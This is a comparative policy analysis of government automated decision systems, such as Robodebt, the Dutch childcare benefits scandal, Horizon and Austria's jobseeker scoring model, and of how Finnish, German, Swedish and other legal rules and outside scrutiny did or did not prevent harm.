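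Poland's state audit office criticised the profiling system used in job centres, and the national human rights commissioner challenged it before the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal ruled that parliament had to specify in a statute, not leave to a ministerial regulation, which data the job centres could use. The government gave up the profiling in 2019, after job centres had been sorting people for about five years. Finland faced a similar constitutional objection but changed its law to allow some automated decisions.

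Austria's data protection authority acted before a model developed by the public employment service went into use nationwide. The model predicted each jobseeker's chances of finding work from data such as age, education and employment history. According to *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), it sorted people into three groups, and its data also included gender and care obligations. The service planned to spend its more expensive support mainly on the middle group, so a wrong score might have denied someone a training course.

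The authority banned the system in August 2020. European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they significantly affect people, and the authority thought that advisers might simply follow the score. The employment service replied that its advisers made the decisions. The courts then took five years to settle the argument:

- In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban.
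- In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling and called for a fresh review. Two weeks earlier, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court had held that a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Administrative Decisions*, discuss the two cases together.
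- On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found no breach, because the advisers had kept full authority over decisions, as reported in Eurofound's *Austrian court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025).

Austria's employment service won in court, but it had to delete all the system's data after the ban, and the project is permanently over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The regulator therefore used a legal argument that it eventually lost to prevent whatever harm the scoring would have done. The final ruling also depends on how advisers would have behaved, and Polish staff, who could also override their system, almost never did.

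### Child protection tools in New Zealand and Denmark

In 2012 New Zealand's government announced that it would explore using a model to predict which young children were at risk of abuse or neglect. Researchers at the University of Auckland built one that scored children under two from their family histories and circumstances. The government meant to offer support at home to the families of children with high scores.

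The government made the model public, which let academics look for problems. Redden and colleagues summarise their objections. The variables with the most weight were proxies for poverty, so the model would direct attention to poor families. Social workers would then record more problems in those families, and the new records would seem to confirm the scores. The academics also objected that if officials scored all newborns and intervened in families that social services didn't already know, more than half of those interventions would be mistakes. But an ethics review commissioned by the ministry had concluded that officials could deal with many of the concerns.

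Officials next planned an observational study in which they would score newborns, do nothing with the scores, and later check which children came to harm. This is a sensible way to test a prediction, because helping the high-scoring families would make it hard to tell whether the scores had been right. But it would also have meant not using the scores to help children whom the model rated as in danger. Anne Tolley, who had recently become the responsible minister, cancelled the study in 2015 and objected to treating children as "lab rats".

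Tolley's decision spared families from false suspicion, but it also meant that nobody found out how well the model worked. Some of its developers later built similar tools elsewhere, including one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

Denmark dropped a similar idea in 2018. Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, wanted to combine records about families to find vulnerable children early. Its model gave parents points for risk factors, such as 3,000 for mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment and 500 for unemployment. The national government proposed extending this kind of early detection nationwide as part of a package on deprived neighbourhoods. After heavy criticism from the press and privacy advocates, the government shelved the plan, and Gladsaxe never got the permission it needed to combine the records.

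### Tests before and after launch

Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg treated their burglary prediction software, PRECOBS, as an experiment from the start. The software used past burglaries to identify areas where another was likely within days. An operator checked each prediction before sending it to local officers. The police consulted their data protection officer early on and asked the Max Planck Institute to evaluate the pilot.

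The evaluation of PRECOBS found moderate benefits in cities and few in rural areas. About half of the officers supported the software and half opposed it. After four years and roughly €500,000, the state's interior minister accepted the advice to spend the money on other police work. PRECOBS posed less danger than the welfare systems because it made predictions about places, not people. It was also easy to abandon because the police had only presented it as a trial.

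Illinois discovered many of its tool's flaws after launch. In 2015 its child welfare agency bought a tool that scored each child reported to its abuse hotline from 1 to 100. Redden and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out an impact assessment or tested it with users. The tool gave 369 children under nine a 100 percent chance of death or serious injury within two years. Thousands of urgent alerts overwhelmed caseworkers, yet the tool failed to flag two children whose deaths caused a public outcry. A new director let the contract lapse in December 2017, saying the tool wasn't predicting the bad cases. An internal investigation had also found that the agency awarded the contract improperly, without competition, so the poor predictions may not have been the only reason for ending it.

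Johnson and colleagues contrast two American states that used algorithms to allocate home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Arkansas introduced its algorithm before dealing with objections. Many disabled people lost hours of care, and no one in the state could explain to one of them why. Ending the system took three years and a state court ruling. The state paid US$460,000 to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others got no compensation.

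Missouri published its proposed algorithm before using it. Legal aid groups, researchers and home care nurses then filled in the new assessment for 1,200 patients and estimated who would lose care, so they could present that evidence while the rules were still a draft. In the cases they studied, Johnson and colleagues found that some organisations that announced their plans this early dropped them before anyone was harmed.

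### Counting cancelled systems

Redden and colleagues tried to count systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They asked researchers and campaigners for examples, searched news reports and official documents, and examined 12 cases in more depth, with 23 interviews. They did most of this work in 2020 and found 61 systems, more than half of them in North America. Policing and justice accounted for 32, welfare and benefit fraud for 12, and child protection for five.

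| Factor in the decision to pause or cancel | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
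| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

Most systems had several factors against them, about 2.4 on average. Of the 19 cases in the legal action row, nine were city councils banning facial recognition or predictive policing, and only ten were legal challenges in the usual sense. Eight of those ten had succeeded when the study appeared, one was pending, and in the other the government dropped the system before the court could review it.

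A government that cancelled a system did not necessarily avoid a disaster. The study suggests that about half of the 61 cancelled systems ended before full use, but 18 of these were bans or moratoriums, many of them on police use of facial recognition, and some of the police forces may already have tried the technology. Of the other 43 systems, public bodies had already put 31 (72 percent) into use, including Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, and the remaining 12 ended during development or after a pilot.

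Johnson and colleagues instead wanted to understand how campaigns against an algorithm unfold, and they included private products such as chatbots and hiring tools. They collected cases from research papers, three databases of AI incidents, web searches and conversations with experts. They chose 40 varied, well-documented cases, and stopped adding more when further cases taught them nothing new. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems.

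The researchers picked the cases, so the 60 percent figure doesn't measure how often campaigns succeed. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it. PredPol, a crime prediction tool, is listed as abandoned, although dozens of American cities had contracts for it.

The study is more useful for explaining why some systems last longer than others. Most of the abandoned systems ended because the organisations responsible chose to end them, and few explained why. When courts forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for Medicaid recipients in Idaho spent more than US$40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement. Consumer products were abandoned faster than government systems, partly because people often don't know that an agency is scoring them. Systems that other procedures depended on were also harder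 to remove. When the courts struck down care algorithms, officials had to quickly train human assessors.

### Gaps in the lists

Neither study shows how often governments cancel bad systems, because nobody knows how many systems exist. Redden and colleagues found that most of the governments they studied published no register of their systems.

How the researchers found their cases also affects the reasons they report. Suppose governments cancel 100 systems, 20 of them after a press investigation and 80 quietly after a failed test. Researchers who rely on news and public documents might find 18 of the first group and only 8 of the second. The press would then appear to have been involved in 69 percent of cancellations, when the true figure is 20 percent. These counts probably exaggerate how often newspapers and campaigners were involved, though both may well matter a great deal.

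The stated reasons for stopping a system can mislead. The Los Angeles police said they dropped PredPol in April 2020 because of the pandemic's effect on their budget, while campaigners who had fought it for years credited their own protests. Both explanations could be right. Johnson and colleagues suspect that organisations have motives they don't publish, such as pressure from shareholders.

Neither study weights its cases by harm, so in the count of 61, a city that banned facial recognition before its police had used it has the same weight as Robodebt.

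## The case that legal limits on automation made the difference

On one view, some countries avoided a disaster like Robodebt because their laws require specific permission before a machine may make a decision, and leave any decision that calls for judgment to officials. Lawmakers then block an unlawful scheme while it is still a clause in a bill, before it affects anyone. Systems blocked this early rarely appear on lists of cancelled systems because they were never built.

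The Australian department would have needed a clause permitting its method, which assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight unless they proved otherwise. Ministers would have had to defend that assumption in public, years before it reached a judge.

Refusing to allow automation when a law is drafted prevents every wrong decision the system would have made, while a court can only shorten the time until somebody corrects the errors. Keeping judgment with officials should also lower the error rate of the remaining automation, because software then handles only the cases that recorded facts can settle.

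### Finland's tax computers

Most of the evidence for this view comes from Finland. Its tax administration has used automated decisions since the 1990s, according to the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the bill that gave the practice a legal basis. By then the computers were making at least 14.5 million decisions a year, about 5 million of them on personal income tax. The software passed cases that met certain programmed conditions to an official and decided the rest itself. The agency had set up this system through internal decisions, and no statute specifically permitted it.

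The challenge began when taxpayers complained about incorrect tax decisions (Hirvonen 2022, *Regulating Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*). In 2018 Finland's Deputy-Ombudsman, who shares the Parliamentary Ombudsman's work of supervising public bodies, asked the tax administration to explain its automated process. She concluded on 20 November 2019 that the process was unlawful. No precise legislation governed it, and nobody had properly worked out how it would protect taxpayers' rights or who would answer for mistakes.

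Who is accountable for a decision matters more in Finland than in most countries, because the constitution makes each official personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone harmed by an unlawful act can demand the official's prosecution, but if software decides, there may be no such official. The tax administration had tried to fill the gap by naming a "process owner" for its automated decisions. The Deputy-Ombudsman called such titles fashionable but imprecise in her comments on the draft law on automated decisions, *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, 2022). She also opposed making officials put their names to decisions made by a machine.

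### Bills that failed

Since May 2018, European data protection law has generally forbidden significant decisions made by machine alone unless a statute permits them or another exception applies. Finnish ministries therefore put clauses permitting such decisions into four bills in 2018 and 2019, covering immigration, social security and patient insurance. All four went to the Constitutional Law Committee, whose members of parliament check bills against the constitution with advice from legal scholars. Finland has no constitutional court, so the committee's opinion largely settles whether a bill can pass in its existing form.

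The committee found all four clauses too vague. The first immigration bill, for example, would have let software decide unless the nature of the case, equal treatment, a child's interests or "another special reason" required otherwise. That would have left the agency to choose which cases to automate. The second immigration bill made the agency's director general responsible for every automated decision. The committee called this artificial because the director general would have no real part in the decisions. It also told the government to stop proposing separate clauses for each agency until it had examined the general question.

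The immigration plan was fairly cautious. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, report that the agency wanted to fully automate only straightforward decisions in the applicant's favour. It decided about 71,000 residence permit cases in 2019 and approved 87 percent of them, so at most about 62,000 of those decisions could have been made without an official. Applicants were already waiting a long time, and some foreign students missed the start of their courses. The committee's objection probably prevented some errors, but it also delayed correct approvals.

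A second watchdog, the Chancellor of Justice, examined Kela, the national social insurance institution, on his own initiative. He concluded in April 2021 that it had no legal basis for its automated decisions either. Those decisions included about 70,000 a year that ended housing allowances and 200,000 that ended or adjusted basic unemployment benefit.

Neither finding stopped the tax administration from automating decisions. It estimated that doing the work without automation would take about 2,000 extra staff and at least €110 million a year. At 14.5 million automated decisions a year, it made roughly 50 million more between the Deputy-Ombudsman's ruling and the new law.

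### What the 2023 law allows

The new rules took effect on 1 May 2023. The official Swedish text, Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), sets these conditions for closing a case without an official's approval:

- Nothing in the case may need individual consideration, unless an official has already considered that part.
- The software must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance from the applicable law.
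- The person must be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to reconsider the whole decision, and software may not decide that request. The right to reconsideration falls away if the authority granted what the person asked for and nobody else is affected.
- The decision must state that it was automated and where to find the agency's decision to start using the system.

A companion act requires agencies to document the processing rules, test the system, monitor its quality and record who is responsible for each task. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) notes that criminal liability for these duties also covers public employees who are not civil servants, because many of them build and maintain the software.

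The law also keeps learned models out of fully automated decisions, though only the government's explanation of the bill makes this clear. The Deputy-Ombudsman had warned that the words "processing rules" alone wouldn't exclude software that learns, and had suggested requiring rules that are fixed in advance and unchanging. The final text requires people to prepare the rules beforehand but doesn't say that the rules can't change themselves. Officials may still use learned models to support their decisions.

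Finnish agencies had 18 months, until 31 October 2024, to bring existing systems into line with the reform. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, promised to publish its decisions to use older systems within that period. Finnish Customs (2024) announced three weeks before the deadline that it would soon expand its use of automated decisions. The reform restricted automation, but it also legalized what most agencies were already doing.

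### Would the Finnish rules have stopped the four disasters?

Applying the 2023 law to the four disasters gives a mixed result. Michigan's system would clearly have failed the law's test, because whether someone intended to deceive the agency is a question about an individual. Software could not have answered it from a multiple-choice form or the lack of a reply.

Robodebt would probably have failed under the Finnish law too. Someone in the department would have had to document the averaging rule well enough to show that it was lawful, and an identifiable official would have been liable for that work. An official would also have had to handle every request for reconsideration. But the Finnish law doesn't settle who must prove what. The Finnish tax administration makes about 80,000 automated estimates a year when returns for certain taxes, such as value added tax, are missing. This resembles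 Robodebt in that a computer estimates a bill when somebody fails to reply, but tax law requires the taxpayer to file and lets the agency estimate if the return doesn't arrive.

The Dutch childcare model and Horizon would both have escaped the law almost entirely, because staff made the final decisions.

Finland considered a broader rule in 2021. The draft also covered preparatory work and other official actions if they significantly affected someone, which might have included risk scores that lead to investigations. Agencies replied that they had trouble telling which of their activities it covered. The government dropped the broader rule, partly to avoid burdening agencies unnecessarily.

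In Finland, a parliamentary committee stopped plans to automate immigration decisions before launch, but the tax and social insurance systems ran for years without legal permission before watchdogs caught them. Those systems caused no known disaster during that time, so something other than a statute must have kept the harm down. It probably helped that most of the tax decisions applied a fixed calculation to facts that nobody disputed.

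Some mistakes did get through. In 2015 a Kela system ignored one student's military service when it calculated how long he had studied. Kela sent the result to the tax administration, whose software then refused him a deduction. Kela corrected the decision by hand in May 2019, and he got the impression that many other people's decisions needed correcting.

### How other countries grant permission

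Most of the foreign rules in this table come from the Finnish bill's survey of 2022 and from Mäntylä and colleagues' later comparison.

| Country | Who permits a machine to decide | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finland | One general act, then the agency's own published decision | No individual consideration, prepared rules, human review |
| Germany | A separate statute or regulation for each field | No discretion and no room for judgment |
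| Sweden | One general act | None in that act |
| France | One general act | No sensitive data, no automated appeals, no software that rewrites its own rules |
| Hungary | A general act and rules for each field | No judgment needed, all data available, no opposing party |
| Estonia | Separate statutes, including those on tax and unemployment insurance | Vary by field |
| Denmark | No general rule | Ordinary administrative law |
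| Norway (2022) | No general rule | Ordinary administrative law |
| Canada | A directive to federal agencies | Stricter duties at each of four levels of risk |

Germany fits the argument for legal limits most closely. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if another legal rule permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor judgment. Discretion means choosing between outcomes, such as whether to waive a debt, and judgment means assessing a vague condition, such as whether somebody is reliable. A German agency therefore can't decide for itself that a type of case is simple enough to automate, as a Finnish agency now can.

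German social security law also requires agencies that automate decisions to consider relevant information claimants provide about their own case, even if the standard process has no place for it. A Robodebt recipient who wrote "I only worked from January to June" would have had a strong argument under this rule.

The German restrictions mostly concern the final decision, so the selection of cases to investigate needs its own rules. Hadwick and Lan compared the Dutch, French and German tax authorities after the childcare benefits scandal, and German law differs most from what happened in the Netherlands in how cases are selected. The German tax code allows risk management software but requires officials to examine the cases it flags. It also requires random checks and regular reviews of whether the system works, and it lets officials pick further cases themselves. Random checks are especially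 useful because they reveal how often the unflagged cases are wrong. Without them, an office can't tell whether its software detects fraud or just flags the people it was set up to target. But the code also forbids publishing details that could help tax evaders, so outsiders may struggle to spot a biased factor.

Sweden is the hardest case for the legal explanation. Section 28 of its 2017 Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows decisions to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. It sets no limits on which cases may be automated. Agencies must still follow the general rules on hearing people, giving reasons and correcting mistakes, but no statute sets special requirements for automated systems. In 2020 the national auditor recommended better monitoring and documentation. Yet Sweden has no known disaster on the scale of Robodebt, and its employment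 service caught its own wrong sanctions, though it nearly missed them.

Denmark has also automated decisions in areas such as tax and student grants without a general statute on automation. If governments needed strict permission rules to avoid a disaster, we would expect more trouble in these two countries than anyone has found.

Mäntylä and colleagues found that the rules mostly don't follow a country's legal culture. Finland and Sweden share much of their administrative tradition but chose very different rules, while Hungary, with a different history, chose limits close to Finland's. This makes it harder to dismiss the law as a by-product of culture. But Hungary's limits come with weaker remedies. Someone unhappy with a Hungarian automated decision can ask the authority to examine the case again in a full procedure but has no ordinary appeal. The researchers think the lack of an ordinary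 appeal would violate Finland's constitution.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires agencies to complete an impact assessment questionnaire rather than get parliament's permission. The answers place each system at one of four levels. All systems need testing, monitoring, documentation and a way for people to challenge decisions. Requirements for outside review and staff training increase with the level, and at the upper levels a human must make the final decision.

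The directive's biggest advantage over the Finnish law is that it covers tools that only assist an official, so a Canadian version of the Dutch risk model would have needed an assessment. The directive's weakness is that the agency answers the assessment questions about its own project. It is also an internal government instruction, not a statute, and it doesn't bind provinces or cities.

### Review after the event

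The United Kingdom, the United States and Australia, the three countries in Ng's comparison, rely mainly on challenges after a system has started. British data protection law gives people some protection in advance, since an agency that makes a decision entirely by machine must tell the person, who then has a month to ask for a new one. Beyond that, a claimant usually needs a ground that a court recognises, and these grounds differ between the three countries.

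In the United States, the constitutional right to due process has been the most powerful legal limit on automation. Michigan claimants used it to win the right to damages. It also helped teachers in Houston, whose school district used secret software to score their performance. A federal judge let their case go to trial in 2017 because they couldn't check scores that could cost them their jobs, and the district later settled. In the Arkansas home care case, the judges stopped the algorithm on the narrower ground that the state hadn't given proper public notice of the change, so they didn't have to decide whether the algorithm was accurate.

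British claimants have relied on reasonableness, privacy and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, whose software counted wages by monthly assessment period. A parent whose payday fell close to the end of a period could appear to earn two salaries in one month and none in the next, so her benefit swung from month to month. The court held that it was irrational for the minister not to fix this. That year it also ruled against a police force's use of facial recognition, partly because the force hadn't done enough to find out whether the software was biased.

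Australia has no national bill of rights, so its cases depend more on the wording of each statute. The Amato case depended on what evidence the Social Security Act required. An earlier ruling shows a risk of this approach. A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt, but the tax office later demanded the interest. In 2018 the Federal Court held, by two judges to one, that no official had made up their mind, so there was no decision for him to rely on. Reasoning like this could leave people with no decision to challenge when a computer makes a mistake.

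All these challenges depended on people noticing that something was wrong. The Universal Credit claimants could see their payments jump from month to month, while many Robodebt recipients assumed that the government's arithmetic was right.

Courts play a small part in Finland too. Researchers on a Nordic Council of Ministers project observed that courts across the Nordic and Baltic countries are largely absent from the control of digital administration, and that Nordic ombudsmen take the lead. Finland differs from the common-law countries mainly in its parliamentary committee.

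### Robodebt was already illegal

One objection is that Robodebt was already illegal in Australia. It broke the Social Security Act, and the department went ahead even though some of its officials knew of the problem. The department might have ignored a legal limit on automation too.

Australia's social security law had allowed computer decisions since 2001, but the permission was so broad that no one had to explain a particular method. A defender of legal limits can reply that this is the whole difference between the Australian clause and the German one, which bars machines from making decisions that require judgment, in any field. Requiring specific permission also gives opponents a simpler case. They only have to show that no statute covers the system, whereas the Robodebt claimants had to show that the arithmetic behind their own debts was unsound.

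The reply is good, but the conduct of Finland's agencies weakens it. European law required a legal basis for automated decisions from May 2018, and the tax administration and Kela carried on without one until 2023. Robodebt also began without a new statute, so a committee that only reads bills would never have seen it. A rule requiring permission therefore has to be backed by someone who looks for agencies that automate without asking.

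### When the lawyers are wrong as well

Norway's benefits scandal is a harder problem for the legal explanation, because nobody there knew they were breaking the law. The labour and welfare agency, NAV, required people on sickness benefit and two related benefits to stay in Norway. But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose rules let people take these benefits with them to other member countries. NAV stopped payments to people who had travelled, wrongly demanded money back from thousands and reported some for fraud, and dozens went to prison.

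NAV admitted in October 2019 that it had applied the wrong rule for years. A government-appointed committee found in its 2020 report, *Blindsonen* ("The Blind Zone"), that the ministry, prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and legal scholars had all overlooked the European rules. The Supreme Court had made the same mistake in a 2017 case and corrected it only in 2021, when it acquitted a man whom lower courts had convicted over stays in Italy.

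Officials made these decisions themselves, so the case doesn't show that automation rules fail. But suppose NAV had asked to automate them. "No benefit while the claimant is abroad" is a clear condition that needs no discretion, and border or bank records might be enough to apply it, so it would have passed both the German and Finnish tests. Nobody reviewing the draft would have objected, because they all misread European law in the same way, and the software would then have applied the rule to more people, more quickly.

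One reply is that automation forces an agency to write its rules down. In 2019, a Norwegian law committee proposed that agencies should document and normally publish the legal content of their systems, for example as pseudocode, a plain outline of a program's steps. Publication makes errors easier to find, but it would probably have helped less here, because the requirement to stay in Norway was already public and generations of lawyers had read it. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits had the same problem, since the highest benefits court accepted it for years.

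### Exceptions to the Finnish rules

Finland has also begun to make exceptions to its safeguards. The ban on automated review was one of the clearest rules in the 2023 reform, yet the Finnish Government proposed amendments to eleven tax and customs acts that would let software decide some requests for correction. Finnish Customs can now process claims for the revision of import decisions this way. Many such requests are simple, such as correcting a typing error, and a person would add little except delay. But the reform required a human because a wrongly programmed rule will produce the same wrong answer the second time.

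The larger question is whether the Constitutional Law Committee can still refuse a government that badly wants something. In 2024 parliament passed a temporary border security act that restricts asylum seekers' legal remedies, and extended it in 2025. Most of the scholars who advised the committee objected, but it let the bill go ahead as an exception to the constitution, and the government won the five-sixths majority this requires. Mäntylä and colleagues see this as a departure from Finland's tradition of protecting the individual. The act isn't about automation, but the same committee reviews automation laws. It turned down the immigration service's software when the main consequence was slower permits, and it has not yet had to refuse an automated scheme that ministers considered urgent.

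## The case that outside scrutiny made the difference

Another explanation for the disasters is that countries differ in whether someone outside an agency can see its errors and force it to stop. On this view, every large agency makes mistakes, and a few knowingly break the law. Finland's tax computers had been deciding cases for about two decades before a deputy ombudsman asked how they worked and found that no statute permitted automated decisions. This explanation holds that her question mattered more than the missing statute.

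Few outsiders have both the information to find errors and the power to get them corrected, since ombudsmen usually can't give orders and courts see only the cases that people bring. If this view is right, outsiders in the four disasters should have lacked one or the other. Scrutiny should also work mainly by getting errors corrected sooner, even if agencies don't write better software.

### Do checks prevent fiascos?

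Bovens and 't Hart concluded in their 2016 paper that the biggest fiascos come from closed decision-making, in which a few people hold the authority, cut debate short and shut out dissent. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy has similarly argued since the 1990s that Britain has unusually many large policy disasters, mostly because a government with a majority in parliament meets so little resistance.

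Jennings and Lodge (2015) object in *Comparing Blunders in Government* that nobody had tested this by comparing Britain with other countries. They add that the critics usually already dislike majority rule and rely heavily on politicians' recollections. Governments that need broad consent have their own problems, such as delay and expensive favours to win support.

Jennings and Lodge treat weak constitutional checks as one of four possible sources of blunders. The others are politicians rushing to respond to pressure, policy tools that don't suit the task, and a civil service without the necessary skills. Robodebt could illustrate all four, so a convincing account of one doesn't prove it was the cause.

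Their own comparison covers failed projects in six countries, from stadiums to tax systems, with a score for how badly the planners blundered. It can show whether weak checks are common among failures. But it includes no successes, so it can't show how often governments with weak checks avoid failure.

E. J. Fagan, another political scientist, reported in 2023 that too many checks can also make disasters more likely. Fagan counts courts, second chambers, coalition parties and the media as possible veto players, meaning anyone who can block a change. A government that has to win over many of them may be unable to fix a policy that has stopped working. In Finland, for example, the constitutional committee protected people by rejecting four vague clauses on automation, but the tax administration then kept making automated decisions without any legal basis until 2023.

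The number of checks on a government doesn't explain which countries had disasters. Britain fits Dunleavy's argument, but the Netherlands has coalition governments, two chambers and a Council of State that reviews bills before parliament votes. Australian governments often lack a majority in the Senate, and Michigan's agency answered to state and federal courts. Each place had institutions that could have objected, so any explanation has to account for why they didn't or why nobody listened.

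### The Netherlands: checks that trusted each other

Dutch MPs could have softened the childcare benefit rules before anyone lost money. Most Dutch social security laws contain a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from a rule when it would have unreasonable results. The Council of State advised that such a clause was crucial to prevent "grave injustices", but the government left it out of the general benefits act of 2005. The government wrote in its explanatory notes that parents should be aware of the financial risks of a wrong estimate. MPs paid little attention to what would happen to a family that had to repay a whole year's benefit.

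Parliament had another chance in 2013, when the government proposed tougher penalties after a fraud by a Bulgarian gang. The Council of State warned that the bill would weaken claimants' legal position and that parliament was moving too fast to examine it properly. The junior finance minister warned that strict rules could hurt innocent people, but most MPs asked for stricter ones. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously within about six months.

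Those who later asked critical questions got poor answers. Ministers routinely withheld documents, arguing that these contained officials' personal opinions on policy. For years the lower house had incomplete information about the tax office's use of second nationality to select people for checks. The national ombudsman published critical reports on debt recovery and benefits in 2013, 2015 and 2017, but only a few MPs pursued them.

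The courts should have been the last protection. Parents had to object to the tax office before they could go to a judge, and some waited years for a reply. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, applied the all-or-nothing rule to those who reached it and overruled the lower courts that had tried a milder reading of the law. In October 2019 it decided that the law had allowed the tax office to reduce its demands after all. In 2021 it acknowledged that it had not given parents the protection they could expect.

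If the statute allowed fair treatment all along, as that reversal suggests, the judges' reading of it caused much of the harm. Some legal scholars still blame the statute, and a hardship clause would have made the harsh reading much harder to defend.

The checks also reinforced each other's mistakes. Tax officials believed the strict rule was compulsory because the highest court kept upholding it, and the judges believed parliament wanted it. Suppose three independent watchdogs each have a 50 percent chance of catching a fault in any year. The chance that all three miss it for five years is about 1 in 33,000. If two of them trust the third instead of checking for themselves, the chance rises to 1 in 32.

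Outsiders did eventually stop institutions from relying on each other's assurances that the recoveries were lawful. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for many of the families, kept challenging the tax office. The MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions, and reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws published what the tax office had not told parliament. They succeeded because they didn't accept those assurances themselves.

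### Australia: rulings that nobody could read

Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal saw the flaw in Robodebt within months of the full launch. One of them, Terry Carney, who later wrote *The Automated Welfare State*, ruled in several cases from March 2017 that an averaged income figure could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions on social security, so a ruling reached only the recipient and the department.

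The department never appealed the rulings against averaging to the tribunal's second level, which did publish its decisions. An appeal would have risked a public defeat that lawyers could cite in other cases. Instead, the department applied each ruling only to the person who had brought the case and kept averaging for everyone else. Carney writes that the government "gamed" this kind of review, in which a tribunal decides a case again on its facts.

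This secrecy may have prolonged the scheme. If a published ruling had stopped it by September 2017, that would have prevented about 26 months of unlawful debts. At 9,000 a month, that is roughly 234,000 debts, or half the total. But publication might not have been enough. Carney set out the legal case against Robodebt on a public law blog in April 2018, and the department carried on for another 19 months. It stopped only when a court was about to rule.

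The Commonwealth Ombudsman also examined Robodebt early, after complaints surged over the summer of 2016–17. In his April 2017 report, he accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the information the department held. Most of his recommendations were for clearer letters and more help for recipients. Ministers and officials then cited the report for two years as evidence that the scheme was sound.

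The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office about the legal advice they had received, including the 2014 advice that averaging didn't comply with the Social Security Act. The office had also accepted wording the departments proposed for its report. It had legal powers to demand documents and question officials, but relied heavily on their cooperation. Its report did more harm than publishing nothing would have, because critics now had to argue against an independent watchdog as well as the department.

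No one had the job of noticing the pattern across cases. The Administrative Review Council, a body that advised the government on how well tribunals and other forms of review were working, lost its funding in 2015, the year the cabinet approved Robodebt. The government revived the council in October 2024, as the Royal Commission had recommended, and set up a new tribunal at the same time.

### Britain: the computer is presumed right

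British courts had a legal reason to trust Horizon. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this was impractical and that most computer errors were easy to spot. Parliament repealed the requirement while the Post Office was installing Horizon. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

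A defendant could rebut the presumption, but needed some evidence of a fault. In Horizon cases, that evidence was in error logs and transaction data held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more data before her 2010 trial and got only part of it.

Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, had no lawyer when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000. In 2007 the High Court accepted the Horizon figures and ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him. Judgments like this discourage other people from going to court.

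The result changed when a large group could pay for a proper investigation. The 555 claimants in *Bates* had outside funding and experts, and they obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. The judge relied on these records in ruling against Horizon. The facts about the system were largely the same in Castleton's case, but the judge there did not have this evidence.

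Members of the House of Lords tried to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly through a data bill in 2024. The government declined, but in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform it. Nearly every prosecution now involves computer records, and trials would become slower and more expensive if prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every text message and breath test. The ministry therefore proposed to exempt such routine evidence from the reform. A group of lawyers and computer scientists had earlier suggested that prosecutors should disclose a system's error logs and security audits before relying on it. That would have helped Horizon defendants more than rewording the burden of proof.

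The presumption can't account for the whole scandal, because most victims paid without ever going to court.

### Auditors who looked inside

Auditors can examine a system before anyone complains or knows it is faulty. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) is one of the broadest examples. Auditors surveyed 13 agencies, which had made 148 million decisions in 2019. Computers made 121 million of them with no human involvement, and none of the agencies used AI to make decisions. The auditors then looked closely at parental benefit, personal income tax and learner's permits.

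They found that automation had made decisions faster and treatment more uniform, because every case went through the same automatic controls. But the agencies did little to check whether fully automated decisions were correct. The agencies also had weak manual controls on cases with a high risk of fraud or error, and sometimes had no readable record of how the software had reached a decision. Even if only one decision in a thousand had been wrong, there would have been 121,000 errors a year, and the agencies would have had difficulty finding them.

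The auditors' findings complicate the view that scrutiny prevents disasters. Swedish agencies had been automating decisions since the 1970s with limited monitoring, yet nobody has uncovered a disaster like Robodebt in Sweden. Perhaps the decisions were simple enough that few went wrong. Errors may also have gone unnoticed, which is hard to rule out when agencies rarely look for them.

The political response in Sweden was quiet. The government replied in February 2021, and no MP filed a motion in response (Riksdagen, 2021). The Swedish audit office later followed up on 27 of its audits from 2020 and 2021 and reported that agencies and the government had dealt with more than 70 percent of the recommendations (Riksrevisionen, 2025). About 70 percent of the measures they took resulted from the audits, but problems often remained. These figures cover audits on all subjects, so they show only that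 Swedish agencies usually respond to audits.

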